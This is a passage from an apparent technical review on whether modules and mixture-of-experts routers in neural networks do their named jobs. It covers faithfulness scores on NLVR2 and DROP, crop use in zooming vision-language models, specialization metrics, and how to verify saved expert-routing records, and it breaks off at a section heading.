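Subramanian and colleagues measured how often modules do their named jobs. A network has what they call module-wise faithfulness if each module has learned its intended operation. They judged this by checking whether each module's outputs were correct, and they gave the networks correct programs so that a parsing mistake would not count against a module.

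Their first dataset was NLVR2, in which a network receives two photographs and a sentence and classifies the sentence as true or false. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and a module such as find gives each box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. A box counted as selected if the module gave it a probability above 0.5, and as correct if it also overlapped sufficiently with an annotated box. The researchers combined precision (the share of selected boxes that were correct) and recall (the share of annotated boxes that were found) into an F1 score between 0 and 1. The highest possible average was 0.89 because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

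The second dataset, DROP, contains questions about passages of text, many of which involve counting or comparing numbers. Here a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the correct phrases for 215 questions, and the score is

I = −Σ log(probability that the module puts on phrase i), summed over the marked phrases.

A lower score is better. If one phrase is marked, a module that gives it a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6. A module with two phrases to find has to divide its probability between them, so its best possible score is 1.39. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging one network alone.

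On NLVR2, the most accurate modular network got 71.2 per cent of the answers right, and LXMERT, a comparable network without modules, got 71.7 per cent. But the modular network's faithfulness score was only 0.11. Across all the examples, about 7 per cent of the boxes its modules selected were correct.

In one case the network produced the correct count of three, even though its find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. In another, the sentence was "All the dogs are black", and the program compared the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. A basic network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to find doing part of filter's job.

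### Why a powerful count module hurts

The network that scored 0.11 had a flexible count module, called Layer-count. This module received the probabilities from the module before it and the visual features of every box, which it passed through small neural networks. Those features came from a transformer that had already processed the image and sentence together, so they could contain much of the information needed to answer. If the count module can get the answer from them, training will do little to correct the find module.

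Sum-count is the opposite extreme. It has no parameters and adds up the probabilities, so if the total is 1.2 and the answer is 2, training can only fix the error by changing what the earlier modules select. But it counts an object twice if two overlapping boxes cover it, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each add one nonexistent object to the count. Graph-count is a compromise with fewer than 300 parameters. It learns to discount overlaps and low probabilities, and has no access to the visual features.

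| Network on NLVR2 | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, supervised modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Limiting the count module more than doubled faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The limit alone could not solve the problem, because two wrong boxes also add up to 2.

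### Isolated words and supervised steps

A module can also do another module's job because of how the text is encoded. Modern language encoders represent each word using the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. The find module can then search for red cars directly, leaving the filter module nothing to do. In one example, find selected none of the llamas in a picture, probably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was searching for llamas that were eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word not assigned to the module, find selected the llamas. On average, blanking out words this way raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

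They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on a different set of images, for which the positions of objects were known. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. Both changes together gave 0.47, still only about half the maximum. The scoring was rather strict about boxes that nearly matched. Under a more lenient rule, the best network scored 0.62 and the Layer-count network 0.25, so the gap remained.

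Supervising intermediate steps worked well on DROP too:

| Network on DROP | Answer score (higher is better) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with some example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Same, with supervised modules | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No example programs, with a bypass module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, no bypass module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

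Simple rules automatically generated the extra supervision, which covered only the modules that pick out numbers and dates. The `find` module received none, yet its score improved from 13.7 to 7.6. Correcting one module apparently made the others less able to do jobs other than their own.

The bypass module in the table, extract-answer, predicts the answer directly from the text. It raised the answer score by 2.7 points, but a program that consists only of extract-answer explains nothing and gives the other modules no training.

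Removing modules can also do harm. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the `find` module should locate every touchdown and a sorting module should pick the longest. Without the sorting module, `find` has to do both jobs. Subramanian and colleagues call the resulting score of 8.4 a deterioration, which makes sense only if it is compared with the supervised network's 6.5.

*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of networks that answer questions about images, says that designers who want modules to do the jobs they are named for must either give the modules less capacity or add more annotation to the training data. It also cites a more encouraging case, a network that marks out objects in images. Its modules mostly did their named jobs, although one had become a preprocessing step.

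On NLVR2, networks with more faithful modules did not handle unfamiliar programs better, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On DROP, a network trained on "maximum" and "greater than" questions scored 32.3 on "minimum" and "less than" questions, or 78.3 if its modules had received extra supervision.

### Agreement with people

Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using human labels to test whether an explanation is faithful. Such labels reflect what people think a model should do, and an explanation ought to be just as accurate when the model is wrong. By this argument, a module could behave consistently and still score badly only because people understand its name differently.

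The objection is sound if the question is whether a module has a stable function, meaning that one description holds whenever the module runs. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that always adds two digits correctly but uses the symbols meant for the left digit to represent the right one. A reader who discovered the swap could exchange the labels and read the record accurately. A little human labelling can also prevent some of these mix-ups. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to settle which symbol stands for which digit, because the final answers alone may leave this undecided.

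The names in a program are human words, and a reader of find(dogs) relies on their ordinary meaning, so comparison with human annotation is the right test. The annotators only had to mark the dogs, not judge whether an explanation was faithful, a judgment that Jacovi and Goldberg consider impossible. Relabelling the module would not have fixed the llama example, because what find did there seems to have depended on the rest of the sentence.

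A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't distinguish a module that does a different job from one that does its named job badly. The average score for find was 0.71 for dogs, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Find may have been doing something else in the last two cases, but it may also have been poor at recognizing rare objects. Either way, a reader could trust the word "find" much more in a program about dogs than in one about safety pins.

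### Models that zoom in

Some recent vision-language models leave a similar record. They call a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, then continue their reasoning with the crop. The tool is ordinary software and reliably does its job, but researchers still need to test whether the model crops the relevant region and uses what the crop shows.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined correct answers to questions about small objects in large images, using a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the crops contained the object. At least one crop did in 57 per cent of cases for a model called DeepEyes and 43 per cent for another, Pixel-Reasoner. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used boxes drawn by experts and also found many correct answers with irrelevant crops. On questions that required only recognition, DeepEyes was right 79 per cent of the time, but in nearly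 half of those cases it had made no crop that contained the evidence. The true share of such cases may be higher, because a crop of the entire image would have passed the test.

Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with rewards for crops that contained useful evidence, and its crops improved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, then tested what such models do with a crop. They replaced each model's first crop with one that showed the target or one that didn't, and checked the model's next statement. Even after its training, CodeV reported that the target was not visible in 87.9 per cent of the crops that showed it.

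DeepEyes made the opposite error. It classified the target as visible in 98.8 per cent of random crops that did not contain it, and in 98.0 per cent of plain black images. The objection to human labels has little force for the black images, because no annotator is needed to establish that the target is absent. DeepEyes called the tool on every question in this benchmark, yet it answered 81.8 per cent correctly with the tool and 83.8 per cent without it.

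Zhao and colleagues suspected that too many training questions could be answered without zooming, which would give a model no reason to use the crop. They trained a new model on questions that it answered better when given the correct crop, and rewarded it for answering directly when it could. In 94.5 per cent of cases, it correctly judged whether the target was visible. A version trained without the selected questions or the reward still reached 91.9 per cent. Without an initial set of 1,000 worked examples, the figure was 51.9 per cent, barely better than giving the same reply every time. Many of those examples described a crop and stated whether it showed the target.

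## Whether learned modules settle into separate jobs

A reader can check whether a module named `find` does what its name suggests. When a network learns its own modules, they have only labels such as A and B, so the reader has to work out from the network's behaviour whether each module has taken on a particular job at all.

### Words that trigger a module

Researchers can start by collecting the inputs on which the network chose a module and looking for something they have in common. Kirsch and colleagues did this for the modular GRU by listing example words with the surrounding text, and identified modules for numerals, sentence openings and "the". They link the module for "the" to the network's task of predicting the next word, because the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective.

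Kirsch and colleagues describe their training method as clustering similar inputs, because the controller tends to assign them the same module. But the inputs only have to be similar in the numbers the controller reads, so the groups may not match any category a person would name.

Example words also can't show how reliable a pattern is. Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times in a text, and the controller picks module 4 for 900 of those occurrences but for 9,000 words altogether. Predicting module 4 from the word "the" would be right 90 per cent of the time, while guessing "the" from module 4 in the routing record would be right only 10 per cent of the time. A list of ten cases in which module 4 ran on "the" would look the same if the module never ran on anything else.

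### Six strips and four balls

Goyal and colleagues trained a modular recurrent network to predict the next frame in videos of four balls bouncing off the walls and one another. The training set had 50,000 clips of about 50 frames each. To see what each module was doing, they divided the picture into six horizontal strips and gave each of the six modules only one strip as input. Four modules could be active at a time.

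Early in training, the active modules were mostly the ones whose strips contained balls. Later the correlation weakened. Goyal and colleagues think this happened because the balls move predictably, so a network that has learned how they move doesn't need constant input about them. They illustrate the change with sample frames but give no figure for the correlation.

The experiment was a favourable case for reading a routing record because each module received a fixed part of the picture. An entry therefore showed which part the network was processing, even if the module had no other specialty. A ball moving up the frame passed from one module's strip to the next, so no module could track it throughout. Despite the fixed inputs, the record became a poorer guide to the balls as the network's predictions improved. Training rewarded accurate predictions but not a readable record.

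### Rules with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct way to divide work on real text or video among modules, so it is hard to tell how far a network falls short of it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from rules of their own. Each example consists of an input x and a label c that selects a rule. If x is the pair (1, 2), the correct output is 3 when c selects addition and 2 when it selects multiplication.

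The rules in the experiments were simple too. In the most basic version, each rule is a weighted sum with its own random weights:

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

The version for recurrent networks picks a rule at random at every timestep and uses it to update a state s:

sₙ = A_c · sₙ₋₁ + B_c · xₙ

In the version for attention networks, each rule has its own way of searching a sequence for two items and combining what it finds there.

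The networks always had as many modules as there were rules, and the rules were equally common. Perfect specialization therefore meant one module for each rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | What sets the weight of each module |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because the network has no separate modules |
| Modular | The modules themselves, using both the input x and the label c |
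| Modular-op | A separate function that uses only the label c |
| GT-Modular | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

"GT" stands for ground truth and "op" for operation. Selection in the Modular design is soft, meaning that every module produces an answer and a confidence score that determines the answer's weight.

Given enough capacity, each design can compute anything that the designs below it in the table can. A Modular network could therefore behave exactly like a GT-Modular one. If it doesn't, training failed to find that solution.

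The experiments covered 2 to 32 rules and five sizes of network, and the output was either a number or its sign. For each setting, the researchers drew five random sets of rules and trained every design five times on each, which came to about 20,000 networks. They gave the designs roughly equal numbers of parameters. Every training step used new examples, so the networks could not do well by memorizing old ones.

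### Measures of collapse and specialization

The division of rules among modules can go wrong in two ways. Some modules may be hardly used, which is called collapse, or all of them may be used, but each for a mixture of rules. Mittal and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

One of their measures of collapse looks at the least-used module:

C = 1 − R · min p(m),

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is the share of the total weight that module m receives. With four modules, an equal share is 0.25. If the least-used module has that share, C is 0. If its share is 0.1, C is 0.6, and if the network never uses it, C is 1. A second measure takes into account the underuse of all the modules.

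For specialization, the main question for a reader is how much the module reveals about the rule. The inverse mutual information answers it:

S = 1 − (1 / log R) · Σ p(m, r) · log [p(m, r) / (p(m) · p(r))],

summed over all pairs of a module m and a rule r. Here p(m, r) is the share of the total weight that falls on that pair, and p(r) is how common the rule is. A score of 0 means that the module identifies the rule perfectly, and a score of 1 means that it reveals nothing.

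Suppose there are two equally common rules and two modules. Rule 1 goes to module A 90 per cent of the time and to B 10 per cent of the time, and rule 2 does the reverse. The values of p(m, r) are:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Module B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each module and each rule has a total of 0.5, so p(m) · p(r) is 0.25 for every pair. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 for the common pairs and 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 for the rare ones. The sum is then

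0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.53, so S is about 0.47. This is nearly halfway from perfect specialization to none, even though each module does exactly half the work and C is 0. A reader who takes "A" to mean rule 1 will be right nine times out of ten, but if the errors are independent, the chance of interpreting ten entries in a row correctly is only 35 per cent.

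With soft selection, the measure can give the same score to a network that blends 90 per cent of A's answer with 10 per cent of B's every time it applies rule 1 and to one that uses B alone for one example in ten.

A network can also collapse and still have a better specialization score. With four equally common rules and four modules, A and B might each handle one rule, while C handles two and D is never active. The first measure then gives the worst possible collapse score, C = 1, but S is only 0.25. An entry for module A or B tells the reader which rule applied, and an entry for module C leaves just two possibilities. For someone reading a record, an unused module may be less of a problem than a little mixing.

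Mittal and colleagues used two more measures of specialization. Alignment measures how close the modules' actual weights are to the nearest arrangement that pairs each module with a single rule. For 32 rules there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ such arrangements, so the researchers used a standard algorithm that finds the nearest one without trying them all. Adaptation measures whether the modules' workloads change to match when the researchers change how common the rules are, since a module for a rare rule should be used rarely.

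### How far training fell short

The GT-Modular networks, whose specialization was perfect by design, performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary Modular networks generally did better than the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, a monolithic network was sometimes as good or better.

The trained modules specialized more than modules with random weights would, but they remained far from one module per rule and showed considerable collapse. Both problems got worse as the number of rules increased, so a routing record would be hardest to interpret in networks that have to learn the most rules.

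One possible cause is that the Modular networks chose modules partly based on x, which is irrelevant to the choice of rule. The Modular-op networks ruled out this cause because only the label c determined their weights. They performed better and had less collapse, but their specialization was only marginally better, so irrelevant details of the input explain little of the problem.

A more likely cause is that training did not require the modules to specialize. Every module received the label c along with the input, so a single module could learn several rules and switch between them. As with `find` and `filter`, the training error is the same however the modules divide the work.

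These results don't transfer directly to networks with hard selection, which Mittal and colleagues left for future work. Hard selection might force modules to specialize, or it might make collapse worse. They also used general-purpose training settings without tuning them, and suggested that penalizing uneven use of modules might help. But their networks also had advantages that a language model lacks, because the rules were simple and free of noise and the networks had the right number of modules.

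Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with images. They explained why a network with a router, which they call a gate, should be easy to understand. The gate could learn a sensible way to divide the problem, each module could learn a simpler function, and engineers could trace an error to either the gate or a module. They then examined what the gates and modules had learned from simple generated data, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They found that such networks can be interpretable, but that existing designs and training methods didn't guarantee it, even on such simple data.

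### Modules that compete without a router

If ordinary training doesn't make modules specialize, researchers can reward specialization directly. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, did so for image classifiers, without a learned router:

1. Divide the neurons of a layer into modules, for example 512 neurons into four groups.
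2. Run the layer on an image and measure the strength of each module's response, as the square root of the sum of its squared outputs.
3. Keep the output of the module with the strongest response and set the others to zero.
4. During training, add two terms to the usual error. One penalizes uncertainty about which module should handle each image, and the other rewards even use of the modules across a batch of images.

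The terms in step 4 are the two entropies Hₐ and H_b. Kirsch and colleagues only measured them, to check their controller, but here training lowers Hₐ and raises H_b. In the version that Rossigneux and Haroun used for most of their experiments, the modules also compete for neurons, since one module can become wider only if others become narrower.

Nothing in the extra terms refers to the content of the images. If dogs end up in one module and vehicles in another, the network found that division itself. (The network has to compute every module's response before it can compare them, so a record of the winners lists the modules whose output it kept, not the only ones that ran.)

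Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization by the mutual information between the class of an image and the module that won. It is zero if the winning module is unrelated to the class, and with four modules it cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39. In a small network tested on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, it was 0.649, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary network whose neurons they had divided into four groups. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with competition and 58.8 per cent without.

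A score of 0.649 is still less than half the maximum. Two larger designs scored higher. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, reached 1.065, and a small vision transformer reached 1.117, about 80 per cent of the maximum. Both stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary versions of the same networks.

Competition also compared well with a learned router that had the usual penalties for uneven use. The table gives results for the small network:

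| Modules | Router: accuracy | Router: mutual information | Competition: accuracy | Competition: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 55.5% | 0.78 | 57.8% | 0.89 |
| 16 | 51.0% | 0.90 | 56.8% | 1.30 |

With four modules, the difference in mutual information is about as large as the variation between runs, but with 16 it is clear. The maximum possible mutual information rises with the number of modules, to 2.77 for 16. Relative to that maximum, the modules in the competing networks were about equally specialized at every size, while the modules in the routed networks were slightly less specialized with 16 than with four.

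The modules also partly followed recognizable categories. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun then asked whether a network with more modules subdivides the same groups. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network, 28 per cent also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14 per cent expected by chance. If each of the four groups had split in half, the figure would have been just under 50 per cent.

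This is good evidence that the modules respond to different kinds of image, but a module that responds to dogs may not be able to classify them. In a variant that kept all the modules active during training, which module was strongest still depended on the image's class. But when the researchers switched off all but the strongest module after training, the network's accuracy fell sharply, because each module had come to depend on the rest of the layer.

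Rossigneux and Haroun also removed one module at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that mostly used it with the loss on other classes. In one layer of the network with competition, the losses were 22.4 and 11.4 percentage points, a gap of 11.0. The gap in the ordinary network was 10.6, although its mutual information was far lower. A large increase in measured specialization can therefore come with hardly any increase in this gap, though in the next layer the gap was 18.2 with competition and 6.8 without.

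### Why subject matter seems to determine the expert

A language model has no list of classes or rules to compare its experts against. Researchers usually compare which experts the model uses for texts from different subject areas. The experts often differ, which suggests that some specialize in a subject such as mathematics. Wang and colleagues explain these differences without assuming that any expert specializes in a subject.

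In the models they studied, the router computes its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state h by a matrix P. (In a transformer, the hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer.) The scores of two tokens can therefore differ only by a limited amount:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where the double bars around a list of numbers mean its length, and ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any list. If two hidden states are nearly the same, their scores must be nearly the same too, and the router will usually pick the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter limit that takes into account how hidden states vary in practice. They checked the relationship in the middle layers of five models, using 16 passages of text from the web.

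Two tokens can have very different hidden states but similar router scores, because much of a hidden state has no effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues found many such pairs.

On this account, subject matter affects routing only through the hidden state. Mathematical texts tend to have different hidden states from other texts, so they tend to be routed to different experts. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 100 mathematical texts with 100 passages from the web. Context affects routing in the same way. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" was routed to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a passage about code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

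### When the pattern breaks down

At a finer level, routing was hard to relate to the content of a text. Wang and colleagues took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and examined which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the router's choices. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. If two solutions each relied on 40 experts and shared 30 of them, the overlap would be 30/50, or 60 per cent.

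The overlap was about 60 per cent both for two models' solutions to the same problem and for one model's solutions to two different problems. It was much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. The way a model writes therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does.

This experiment doesn't rule out experts that specialize in mathematics as a whole. Every text was a solution to a mathematical problem, so such an expert would have been active in all of them and increased the overlap in every comparison. The result is evidence that the active experts can't be used to identify the particular problem, which is harder than identifying the subject.

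Wang and colleagues also compared how Ling-mini routed pairs of prompts and the answers it wrote to them. One pair asked for an explanation of the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. The model chose nearly the same experts while reading both prompts. As it wrote its answers, the choices stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The routing of the prompts didn't predict which would happen, so an auditor who stored only that part of the record could not infer which experts the model used for the answers.

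In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost exactly the same experts. The active experts differed only once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later layers were already preparing the model's output, which always begins in much the same way. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

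If this explanation is right, a reader who labels experts by the text that activates them is sometimes looking at the wrong text, because in the later layers the choice of expert may have more to do with what the model is about to write.

### Several unrelated features per expert

*RouterInterp* also rejects the idea that each expert has one subject. It proposes instead that each expert has to handle several topics and patterns, because text contains far more of them than a typical layer has experts. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or unrelated.

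To find out, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. The test had four steps:

1. For each expert, find the 20 features that best predict when the router chooses it.
2. Write a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it most strongly.
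3. Sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters according to their meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster. In late layers, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features were therefore more closely related than a random selection, but much closer to random than to a single subject.

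The method may exaggerate this variety somewhat. It assigns each feature to at most one expert, to pick out what distinguishes the experts. If several experts handle medical text, their medical features may be spread over several lists, which would make each list look less medical than it should.

*RouterInterp* offers two reasons why unrelated features might share an expert. First, features that rarely occur together can use the same parameters without much interference. A legal phrase and a line of code seldom appear at the same token, for example, so one expert could process both. Second, training penalizes uneven use of experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, such as medicine, the penalty still pushes the router to spread the tokens over all the experts, so the router has to split the medical text among several of them.

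Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove, for a simplified model, that the penalty makes the router ignore whatever all the hidden states in a batch have in common. They think this could explain why other researchers found no specialization in models trained with small batches. What the hidden states share changes from one small batch to the next, so the router may never learn which differences are worth keeping.

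The features can also be turned into a written description of when the router chooses an expert. To test these descriptions, *RouterInterp* measured how well a language model could use them to predict the expert's activation. On gpt-oss-20b, they scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens most often sent to each expert. On OLMoE, the feature-based descriptions scored 0.60. Predictions made directly from the features of gpt-oss-20b scored 0.73. That figure comes from a different test, but it suggests that the descriptions leave out some of the routing information in the features.

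The two studies differ more in outlook than in findings. Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, because different hidden states can lead to the same expert. *RouterInterp* finds that unrelated features lead to the same expert, as one would expect if Wang and colleagues are right. Its explanations are better than earlier ones because it first uses an autoencoder to break the hidden state into features, so their quality depends on how well the autoencoder does this.

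Once someone has written the descriptions, a reader could apply them to a stored routing record without the hidden states. But if an expert's top features fall into 11 clusters, at least 11 kinds of feature could explain an entry for that expert. To find out which was present, the reader would need the original text or the hidden state at that token.

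## Whether a stored record matches what was run

A description of an expert helps a reader only if the expert listed in the record actually ran. The model's operator can make a record by saving the router's choices while the model runs. Someone with the same text and parameters can also make one later by running the model again and noting which experts the router selects.

A saved record describes the run in question, but an auditor has to trust whoever saved it. Recomputing the record is an imperfect check, because the second run may have chosen different experts. The saved record may therefore be accurate even if the two records differ.

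### Why a second run can choose different experts

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds thousands of terms at a time.

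*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of addition can differ between programs, and that a single program may switch methods depending on the hardware or on how many requests it is processing at once. Some software can make results independent of the number of requests, but *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that operators often turn this off to gain speed. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different router scores on the same server, depending on other users' requests at the time.

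In an ordinary network, a tiny numerical difference usually has a tiny effect, but top-k selection can make the effect large. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Suppose both programs give expert 2 a score of 1.5, but the first gives experts 7 and 8 scores of 1.2001 and 1.2000, and the second gives them 1.2000 and 1.2001. A difference of 0.0001 then moves 43 per cent of the routing weight from expert 7 to expert 8. The next layer receives a different input, so its router may also choose different experts, and attention carries the difference to later tokens.

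### How often the choices differ

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to measure how often this happens. In it, a language model writes answers to many problems, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and update the parameters with another. The second program has to run each finished answer through the model again, so the same answer can have two records, one saved during generation and one recomputed.

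Ma and colleagues compared the two programs using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and uses eight of 128 experts per token in each layer. The model answered 2,048 mathematics problems. The programs chose different experts in about 10 per cent of all combinations of token and layer. Their choices differed in at least one layer for 94 per cent of tokens, and in about six layers for the average token. If each layer had an independent 10 per cent chance of differing, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have had at least one difference, so the differences were somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

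An auditor who relied on the recomputed record would therefore have at least one wrong entry for nearly every token, even though most entries would be right and nobody had tampered with anything. An auditor who used the operator's own software and hardware would probably find fewer differences, since these figures come from comparing two different programs.

### Replaying the saved choices

Ma and colleagues' remedy was to save the first program's choices and make the second program use them. An earlier form of replay had reused choices that the training program recomputed for itself, so it did nothing about differences between the two programs. In the new version, the routing weight of a recorded expert i is

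gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over the recorded experts j.

The saved record determines which experts appear in the formula, but the second program recomputes the scores s and the experts' inputs and outputs. In the example, replay sends the token to experts 2 and 7 again, but expert 7 now has a score of 1.2000 instead of 1.2001, and its output may differ slightly too.

The table shows the disagreement between the two programs' probabilities for each token. A disagreement is large if one program's probability is more than twice the other's. The average disagreement estimates the KL divergence, which is zero when the two programs give identical probabilities.

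| Model | Large disagreements per million tokens | With replay | Average disagreement | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 | 5.8 | 0.00137 | 0.00070 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,250 | 216 | 0.00406 | 0.00117 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98 | 1.1 | 0.00103 | 0.00050 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 | 0.7 | 0.00037 | 0.00019 |

Replay removed at least 90 per cent of the large disagreements in every model, but in three of the four it only halved the average disagreement. Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, had an average disagreement of 0.00064, so much of what remains after replay probably comes from ordinary numerical differences between the programs.

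*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test of replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38 per cent. Replay makes all the expert choices match by design, so this figure isn't the share of choices it corrected.

How much replay helps training varies. Several of Ma and colleagues' training runs collapsed without it, whereas Zhang and colleagues' runs reached similar rewards with and without it. RadixArk left replay off in the main run its report describes. RadixArk says replay may have little effect when the model keeps changing while it generates answers, because the two programs then differ for many other reasons.

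Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that replay biases training, because an expert that the current router would choose for a token learns nothing from that token if the expert is missing from the saved record. Zheng and colleagues point out that replay also changes the model that training is meant to improve. These problems matter less to an auditor, who wants to know which experts ran, not which ones an updated router would choose.

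### Testing a record that may be false

Replaying a saved record can't by itself confirm that the record is accurate, because the replay runs whichever experts the record lists. If an operator had falsely written expert 90 in place of expert 7, the replay would run expert 90.

An auditor could compare the token probabilities from the replay with those from the original run, since a false entry would often increase the mismatch. But Jin and colleagues show that this comparison can't detect a swap of two experts that have the same routing weight and produce the same output, as the identical modules A and B do.

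The router's scores would probably be a better check. If all the earlier choices are replayed, each layer's input should be close to the original, so each recorded expert should be in the top k or score just below the cutoff. Rounding could explain a recorded expert that missed the cutoff by 0.0001, but it is very unlikely to explain one that ranked 90th out of 128.

### When one text has two records

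Even an honest operator may have two accurate records for the same words. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, serving software keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens. Ma and colleagues consider what happens when engineers update the parameters while the model is halfway through an answer:

1. The model writes the first half with the old parameters, and the software saves its routing choices.
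2. The engineers update the parameters, and the software discards its intermediate results.
3. The model reads the first half again with the new parameters, which produces new results and new routing choices.
4. The model writes the second half, using the new results.

The first half now has two routing records. The old one lists the experts that ran when the model generated that half, and the new one lists the experts whose results the model used to generate the second half. A reader needs both to trace the whole answer. An earlier turn of a conversation would also have two records if an operator updated the model between turns and the software then reprocessed the earlier one.

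Software may also reuse intermediate results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The experts don't run again on the shared text, so the right record for it is the one from the earlier request. Ma and colleagues store the routing choices with the intermediate results so the software can retrieve both together.

The input itself can also change, because many programs store a conversation as messages and convert them back into tokens at each turn. RadixArk warns that this conversion may split the text differently, drop earlier reasoning or reformat the model's requests to outside tools. Recomputing a record from the stored messages may therefore give the model a different input from the original.

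RadixArk's software stores the original tokens and the experts that processed them, and checks whether each incoming message matches one already stored. Its loosest setting compares only the sender's role and the visible text. Under that setting, two messages from the same sender role with no visible text match even if they called different tools, so the stored history can show a call that the model never made in that conversation. The routing entries attached to that call would correctly record the experts used for a different message.

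### The size of a saved record

Saving the choices during the run takes storage. RadixArk gives the size of a record as

(tokens − 1) × layers × k × 4 bytes.

The formula leaves out one token, presumably because the model never has to process the last token it writes. For 10,000 tokens, 48 layers and k = 8, the size is 9,999 × 48 × 8 × 4 = 15,358,464 bytes, or about 15 megabytes. At that rate, a service that processes a billion tokens a day would produce about 1.5 terabytes of routing records daily.

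Four bytes per entry is more than necessary. Ma and colleagues use two, which halves the total, and one byte can distinguish up to 256 experts. Even at two bytes, a record for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 1/128 as much space as the intermediate results the software keeps for attention.

Moving the records can be a bigger problem than storing them. Zhang and colleagues report that replay made each training step 32 per cent longer in veRL, an existing training system, but only 1.9 per cent longer in their own, which sends the routing data directly between graphics processors. An operator who only archived the records would avoid some of this delay.

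### Chosen experts that never process the token

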